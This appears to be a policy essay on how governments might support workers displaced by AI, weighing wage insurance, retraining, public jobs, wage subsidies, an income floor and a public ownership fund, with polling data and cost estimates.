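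Wage insurance gives people more reason to take a lower-paid job, whereas an income floor gives them less reason to. A clerk who used to earn $50,000 and takes a care job for $32,000 would receive an extra $9,000 a year from wage insurance.

These results may not hold on a larger scale. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), an article on the New York Fed's research blog, warns that employers might offer lower wages if they knew many applicants would receive a subsidy. The study also provides little evidence about younger workers. Above all, wage insurance depends on the availability of jobs. A Canadian trial covered 75% of the pay gap but had only modest effects, mainly because people could not find a suitable full-time job within the 26 weeks allowed.

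The payments also end long before the losses do. Someone whose pay falls from $60,000 to $45,000 and stays there for six years, as it did for many displaced workers in Pennsylvania, loses $90,000. Two years of wage insurance would replace $15,000 of that. Some people will find even this unfair, because a former clerk would receive $9,000 more than a colleague who had always done the same care job. Dynan and colleagues suggest that a tax on all workers could fund the scheme, so that people pay for their own insurance.

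#### Does retraining work?

As a share of GDP, the United States spends less than a fifth as much on training and employment services as the average advanced economy. One reason may be that these services have had mixed results. A review by Katz and co-authors, cited by Dynan and colleagues, found large and lasting gains in earnings from programmes that teach skills for industries with strong local demand. But these programmes screen their applicants, so they might do less for the average displaced worker.

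TAA training raised workers' earnings over the following decade, though the effect on yearly earnings had faded by the end. This may be because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted. Short courses that people can repeat would suit such a labour market better than one long course. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), a study of displaced workers in Virginia, found that training and wage insurance may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. A 55-year-old could therefore reasonably take a job with wage insurance instead of training.

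### Why not help only people displaced by AI?

Limiting help to people who lose their jobs to AI would cost less, and voters might be more willing to pay for it. But officials would need to know why each person lost their job, and employers' statements are a poor guide. Employers blamed AI for 21% of the American job cuts they announced from January to November 2026 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). Since March 2025, New York has required employers who file official notices of large layoffs to tick a box if automation contributed. None of the more than 160 companies that filed notices in just over a year ticked it, according to the National Law Review.

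A company may gain from telling investors that AI is replacing its staff, but it has little reason to say so on a form that a regulator will read. If benefits depended on that form, laid-off workers' income would depend on what suited their former employer. Employers would deny using AI if they had to help pay for the benefits, and could otherwise blame AI for every layoff as a favour to their staff.

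Governments are trying to collect better data on layoffs caused by automation. On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed a law requiring employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Osmonbekov describes a bipartisan Senate bill that would improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor. Such data would help economists but would still come largely from employers.

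It is often unclear whether to record AI as the cause of someone's unemployment. An accountant may lose their job because a rival firm used AI to cut its prices, even though their own firm never bought any. A graduate who was never hired has no layoff to report.

The trade programme's test of cause excluded people who probably needed help about as much as those who got it. In the data of Hyman and colleagues, workers at the firms that the Department of Labor turned down had similar earnings and other recorded characteristics to those at the firms it approved.

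Dynan and colleagues suggest looking for signs of structural change instead, such as a mass layoff, shrinking employment in the worker's occupation, or a large pay cut in the next job. Officials could check all of these without asking why the job disappeared.

### Wage subsidies and public jobs

If firms no longer want enough workers, the government could pay them to hire more. Abolishing payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing someone by roughly 15%. To limit the expense, the government could exempt only the first $20,000 of pay, which would cut the tax by up to $3,000 per worker. But most of the money would go towards jobs that were never at risk. Payroll taxes also fund pensions and health care for older people, who regard these benefits as earned.

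If cheap machines cut a human teacher's pay to $2 an hour, a 15% wage subsidy would add only 30 cents. To raise it to $12, the state would have to add $10 an hour, or $20,000 a year for full-time work, in exchange for teaching worth $4,000. The floor would pay the same person $16,000 whether or not they taught.

In the model of Growiec and colleagues, a tax on capital reduces income inequality less if it funds a labour subsidy than if it funds an equal payment to everyone. A percentage subsidy pays most to people with high wages and nothing to people without work.

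The government could also employ people itself. In the 1930s, the Works Progress Administration employed about 3 million Americans, or about 6% of the labour force, the same share that would lose work in the permanent displacement scenario. But modern construction needs skilled workers and expensive equipment, so Dynan and colleagues doubt that public works could absorb so many people today. They think care for children and older people would suit a public programme better. Some of it needs little training, it has obvious value, and many people will want care they cannot afford.

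A job guarantee that paid 10 million people $32,000 a year would cost $320 billion in wages, plus supervision and equipment. Private employers would have to match that wage, which would help low-paid workers but could close some businesses. People too ill to work or caring for a relative would still need another source of income.

A cheaper option is to share the existing work among more people. The government could lower the age for a full Social Security pension from 67 back to 65, or encourage shorter working weeks. This would help only if displaced workers could do the jobs that others gave up, and a displaced clerk could not replace a retiring surgeon.

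### Is income enough?

Paying $20,000 for $4,000 worth of teaching makes sense only if the job has value beyond what the teacher produces and earns. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, measured this value in refugee camps in Bangladesh, where Rohingya refugees may not legally take formal jobs. They randomly assigned 745 adults to receive paid work, the same amount in cash, or neither. Work improved psychological and social wellbeing much more than cash did, and 66% of those employed were willing to keep working for a time without pay. In the 2021 version, they report that cash alone did not improve wellbeing and that men gained most of the benefit from work.

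People in a refugee camp have few other things to do, so work may matter more to them than to someone with friends, hobbies and a garden. Work may also matter partly because others expect it. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with life when they retired, although they still had no paid work. People who retired from a job reported no change. This suggests some of the harm of unemployment comes from breaking a social norm, which might weaken if millions of people had no job.

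#### Should the state pay people to work?

Korinek and Lockwood propose an equal payment to everyone, whether or not they work. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, the Harvard economist Matthew Weinzierl (2025) thinks that a large, permanent UBI would probably do little to help societies through mass displacement in a healthy way. He points out that their model includes no other way to redistribute income. He would consider large negative tax rates, under which the state adds to people's earnings. These could reward tasks that give people meaning but pay little today, as well as new work that draws on distinctively human talents.

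Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* rejects both UBI and universal basic capital. It argues for steering AI towards tools that improve people's jobs, and for creating new work where jobs disappear.

Korinek and Juelfs, in a 2024 paper that Korinek and Lockwood cite, reply that tying payments to work makes people better off only in two cases:

- Work benefits other people, for example by strengthening social ties or political stability.
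- People underestimate what work does for them, such as giving structure to their day.

In any other case, people who value work will choose it without being forced, and everyone else is better off with the money and free time.

The refugee study is relevant to the second case. Two-thirds of the employed refugees would have worked without pay, so they seem to have understood the value of the work well but lacked someone to organise it. This is a better argument for offering public jobs alongside a floor than for withholding money from people who don't work. However, Americans, who have more ways to fill their time, might judge the value of work less accurately, and the study did not measure the benefits of work to other people. If those benefits are large, Weinzierl's subsidies could be worth their cost.

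#### What the public prefers

The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots could do almost any job better and more cheaply than people. Two-thirds thought this would be mostly bad because people need jobs for purpose and dignity, and 21% thought it would be mostly good. When asked how people should get an income in an economy with very few human jobs, 39% chose guaranteed public jobs, 31% a monthly payment to every adult, and 6% no general help, while 24% were unsure. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports that Democrats who had voted for both Biden and Harris leaned towards the monthly payment, while Trump voters and nonvoters leaned towards jobs.

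The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that 52% of 1,041 participants in 64 countries preferred a society with guaranteed jobs, while 39% preferred one with guaranteed income. The participants were volunteers recruited online, and two-thirds were under 35, so they do not represent the world's population. Their answers about cash varied with the question. If AI automated many jobs, 57% would want free public services for their community and 10% would want cash, but 67% wanted a global AI fund to pay people directly. The researchers suspect that people want public services but do not trust governments to provide them.

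Cash payments get more support in surveys that do not make respondents choose between policies. When the Pew Research Center asked 4,135 Americans in 2017 about a future in which machines did many jobs, 60% favoured a guaranteed income and 58% a paid national service programme. In a 2026 poll by Data for Progress, a progressive American polling group, 74% of voters supported taxing AI companies to create jobs and 59% supported taxing them to fund a UBI.

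In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, 40% of 1,000 respondents chose taxing AI companies to pay everyone a dividend when asked which of several policies they wanted, and 37% chose free retraining, which is practically a tie. Many Americans therefore seem to want both work and income, though a jobs programme has a modest lead when they must choose. None of these questions stated how much more tax respondents would pay.

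### Would shared ownership last longer than a tax?

A floor lasts only as long as governments keep collecting the taxes that fund it. A narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, but selling off shares that belong to every citizen would meet more political and legal resistance. Dynan and colleagues think this difference would matter most if owners of capital gained income and, with it, political influence. People may also feel they have earned a dividend on their own shares. Companies work hard to reduce their tax bills in order to increase returns to shareholders, who would then include the public.

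In the essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel consider a future in which machines do all the work. If the state taxes rich people's spending but cannot commit to keeping the tax, the rich can delay spending until the tax falls. Even if the tax were reliable and funded equal payments, a few families would still own the companies. Trammell and Patel therefore argue for high, progressive taxes on capital, especially on large inheritances, with subsidies for small ones. They think only redistributing capital can keep both the means of production and "real power" widely shared.

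They do not accept that democracy must collapse once employers no longer need workers. They think redistribution could become easier while democracy lasts, since the state would no longer need to let people keep high pay as a reward for hard work. So the case for sharing ownership depends on whether ownership would survive a hostile government better than a payment would, not on expecting the rich to seize power.

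Alaska's experience suggests that a fund's capital is safer from political cuts than its dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's payment, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto, but the fund kept its capital.

#### How much would the public have to own?

Under universal basic capital, citizens' income grows with profits without the legislature having to raise it. But Growiec and colleagues warn that people must not be able to sell or accumulate their stakes, or ownership would become concentrated again. The people who sold would probably be those who most needed cash, and in an economy without wages they could not earn the money to buy back in.

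The fund would need very large stakes in companies. If it paid out 4% of its value each year, it would need $19.6 trillion of shares to cover the $784 billion net cost of the poverty-level floor. That is about a third of the $60 trillion at which Mills values all American companies. Shared equally among 340 million people, the $784 billion would come to about $2,300 each. To pay every adult $16,000 a year, the fund would need about $107 trillion of shares, which is more than all the companies are worth.

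#### Problems of running a public fund

The government would first have to get the shares. If it borrowed $1 trillion at 4% to buy them and they returned 7%, it would gain $30 billion a year. If share prices fell by 30%, it would lose $300 billion and still owe the interest. Accepting shares as tax avoids this risk, but if the tax applied only to AI companies, officials would have to decide which companies count.

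Buying only listed shares could also mean missing much of AI's gain, which may already be in the price by the time a company goes public. Trammell and Patel point out that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. To share in AI's gain earlier, officials would have to pick start-ups, and some of their choices would fail publicly.

A fund that owned a third of every large company could decide many votes on directors and mergers. Some politicians would want it to use that power for social aims, while others would fear favouritism and want it to stay passive. Even a passive fund could change course under a later government. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, the most common worry about an AI wealth fund was corruption in handing out the money, which 49% of participants mentioned. Yet 69% of 1,690 American adults want AI firms to transfer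 half their stock to a public fund, according to TechRadar's *The fate of humanity must not be decided behind closed doors*.

Congress could avoid some of these problems by giving each citizen an investment account. Accounts holding unsellable claims on a public fund would protect people from bad decisions but might not feel like property. Ordinary index-fund shares would give young adults real control, including the freedom to sell everything at 18.

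### Which policies could work alongside a floor?

Unemployment insurance and wage insurance complement a floor because their payments depend on past earnings. Under the poverty-level plan, a single person receiving $30,000 in unemployment benefits would gain only $1,000 from the floor, because the surtax would apply to the benefits. When the insurance ran out, their income would fall to $16,000 rather than to zero.

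Wage insurance would also restore some of the incentive to work that a floor removes. Before existing taxes, taking the $32,000 care job would raise the former clerk's income by $16,000 under the floor alone and by $25,000 with wage insurance added. A floor could also be combined with retraining, since it would give people something to live on while they studied.

A general wage subsidy is closer to a substitute for an income floor. It makes little sense for the state to take 50 cents of each extra dollar through the surtax and then return it as a subsidy, when a lower surtax rate would do the same thing more simply.

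Public jobs could replace the floor for people who are able to work. If 10 million displaced single adults took public jobs at $32,000, they would be at the break-even point and gain nothing on net from the floor. The floor's net cost would fall by $160 billion, enough to cover half of their wages.

Ownership could replace a tax-funded floor only if the public owned far more of the economy than any current proposal envisages. A smaller fund could help pay for the floor. If it owned a third of American companies, its dividends could cover the floor's whole net cost, because the take-back would direct the money to people on low incomes.
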